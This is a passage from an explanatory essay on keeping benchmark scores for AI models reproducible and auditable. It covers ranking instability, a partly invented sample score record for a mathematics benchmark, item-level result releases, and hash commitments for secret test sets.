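Adding models to a ranking that combines several tests can change the order of those already in it, another weakness, which Hardt compares to a problem in voting. Suppose an index averages each model's rank on three tests. Model A beats B on two of them and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models join, which come last on the first two tests but beat A, though not B, on the third. A's average rank becomes 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. A dated record would therefore have to list the models as well as the tests.

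The way a test is run can also affect how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of three models with those in HELM, a public collection of evaluation results. On ten benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means the same order. On four others, which required an exact match to a label, it was 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not. These averages are crude, because with three models and no ties, the correlation on each benchmark can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Even so, a reader who cares only about rankings needs to know what prompts were used.

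### A sample record

The entry below shows what a complete record might look like for one model on a mathematics benchmark. The tools, token limits and library versions are the ones Epoch AI uses for FrontierMath, and everything else is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version of 2 March 2026, high reasoning setting |
| Benchmark | Version 1.1, frozen on 15 June 2026, with 290 secret problems |
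| Dates of runs | 5–7 March 2026, one attempt per problem |
| Tools and limits | Python, 30 seconds per call; at most 1,000,000 tokens, with an answer required after 660,000; no internet access |
| Software | Stored copy of the whole test environment, including sympy 1.13.3 and scipy 1.15.2 |
| First release | 70.0% (210 of 300), published 12 March 2026 on version 1.0 |
| Current score | 74.1% (215 of 290), published 15 June 2026 on version 1.1, from the stored answers |
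| Changelog | 15 June 2026: removed 10 problems, of which M had passed 2. Corrected 12 reference answers, which changed 8 of M's marks from wrong to right and 1 from right to wrong |
| Score on the problems that outside reviewers have checked | 76.0% (114 of 150) |
| Leakage | No developer has access. Last search for leaked problems on 1 June 2026, none found |
| Item-level results | For each problem: number and version, exact prompt, response, mark and tokens used. Marks are public; approved auditors can see the rest |
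| Margin of error from the choice of problems | ±5.0 points (95%) |
| Range expected one year after first release | 69–76%, from past revisions |
| Next scheduled revision | 15 December 2026 |

The changelog lets readers check the revision, since 210 − 2 + 8 − 1 = 215. Keeping the 70.0% next to the 74.1% lets them grade a forecast made in April without searching old web pages.

The maintainers estimate the expected range from revisions to earlier benchmarks. Suppose that in the year after first release, the average score on ten comparable benchmarks changed by −1, 0, 0, +1, +1, +2, +3, +4, +6 and +15 points. Nine of the ten changes lie between −1 and +6, so a first release of 70% gets a range of 69% to 76%. The maintainers need revisions from many benchmarks, not just from many models on one benchmark, because a single faulty answer key would shift all those models' scores together.

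Ten benchmarks are a very small sample, and the worst revisions fall outside such a range, as the change of +15 shows. No one could have predicted the much larger changes in version 2 of FrontierMath from its small early repairs. A safety team should therefore treat the published range as the minimum uncertainty to allow for.

### What maintainers publish now

Epoch AI already provides much of this for FrontierMath. The benchmark's page gives the full prompt, the limits and the library versions. It also links to version 1 and offers logs of models' work on public problems. The changelog lists how many problems Epoch AI corrected or removed, but doesn't identify them or show how each change affected each model's score. In its May notice, Epoch AI promised new scores after a human review but didn't give a date.

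Epoch AI's default graph for SWE-bench Verified shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, so readers don't see the old scores next to the new ones. Epoch AI does publish a useful calculation of how much leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks could change a score. A model that solved every other task and none of those 16 would gain 3.2 points. But models had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so the real effect should be much smaller. Most maintainers could do this kind of calculation in an afternoon.

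The benchmark's creators run a separate SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, whose version numbers refer to releases of the software agent that every model uses. They warn that a new version number doesn't necessarily mean anything relevant has changed. According to Android Developers' *Changelog* for Google's Android Bench, on 8 July 2026 the maintainers moved the benchmark to a new testing framework, added several models and archived others, including Claude Opus 4.6. Dated entries like these are helpful, but anyone comparing an archived model with a new one still has to find out whether the new framework affected the scores.

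Ganhotra wants a stricter norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of manual reviews, any requirements that the tests assume but the task doesn't state, the precautions against leakage and the remaining uncertainty. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the maintainers would publish a separate score for that part, as in the sample entry.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes a standard format for raw results, covering the items, test conditions, responses and scores. The format keeps the original question separate from the prompt the model received. The paper's archive, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models tested on each dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

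The archive also shows that total scores can hide why models differ. One older test, part of a set called bAbI, asks for simple deductions about which animal another animal fears. The researchers grouped its questions by which models passed them, and questions with the same answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The models therefore probably differed partly in which animals they tended to name, which a record of total scores alone would not have revealed.

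### Open results and secret questions

Publishing item-level results conflicts with keeping a test secret. A model's correct response usually gives away the answer, and often much of the question, and developers may then collect that response along with other web text. The item-level proposal's answer is that developers can filter known test items out of their training data, and that maintainers can hold some items back, restrict access or wait before publishing. Filtering is the weakest of these safeguards, because standard filters missed most of the near-equivalents of test items in Olmo 3's training data. Restricted access and delays are more convincing, though they also delay outside checks.

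Maintainers can avoid much of the conflict by publishing only the marks, which show whether each model passed each numbered problem. In the sample entry, an outsider with the marks and a list of the ten removed problems could recalculate M's score as 208 out of 290, or 71.7%. They couldn't confirm the further rise to 74.1%, because that depends on comparing M's answers with the corrected key. Somebody with access to the answers has to check that part of the maintainers' work.

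Models' marks on individual questions can also help to find faulty ones. The item-level proposal correlates models' marks on each question with their scores on the rest, using 66 models and 567 questions from MMLU. The correlation was 0.84 for one question but near zero or negative for some others, meaning stronger models did no better on them or even did worse. A wrong answer key or ambiguous wording could cause this. But the method can't detect a faulty question that every model fails, as probably happened with many of FrontierMath's faulty problems.

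*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called PeerBench. Before a test, the people running it publish a hash of the questions and answers, which is a short code calculated from the text. The code doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who sees the text later can use it to check that nothing has been altered. In every round, PeerBench replaces a fixed share of the questions and can release the old ones for research. Outsiders could eventually audit everything, but the test would keep changing, and many errors would be found only after the questions had been used to score models. The old scores would then need revising, which is much easier with a dated record.

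Wohnig and colleagues also warn that a private benchmark gives its curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. Secrecy can slow corrections too. Epoch AI took about 18 months to discover how many of FrontierMath's problems were faulty, while an outsider published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks within a day of OpenAI's recommendation. These are only two cases, and SWE-bench Pro had already been public for some time, but more readers would probably find more mistakes.

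Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the list of broken tasks when a benchmark's tasks are already public, as with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Developers' internal benchmarks are harder to check. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's Expert-SWE. OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 but didn't disclose the tasks or how it had vetted them. If OpenAI had published a hash of the task set before the runs, an auditor could at least confirm later that it hadn't dropped tasks after seeing the results.
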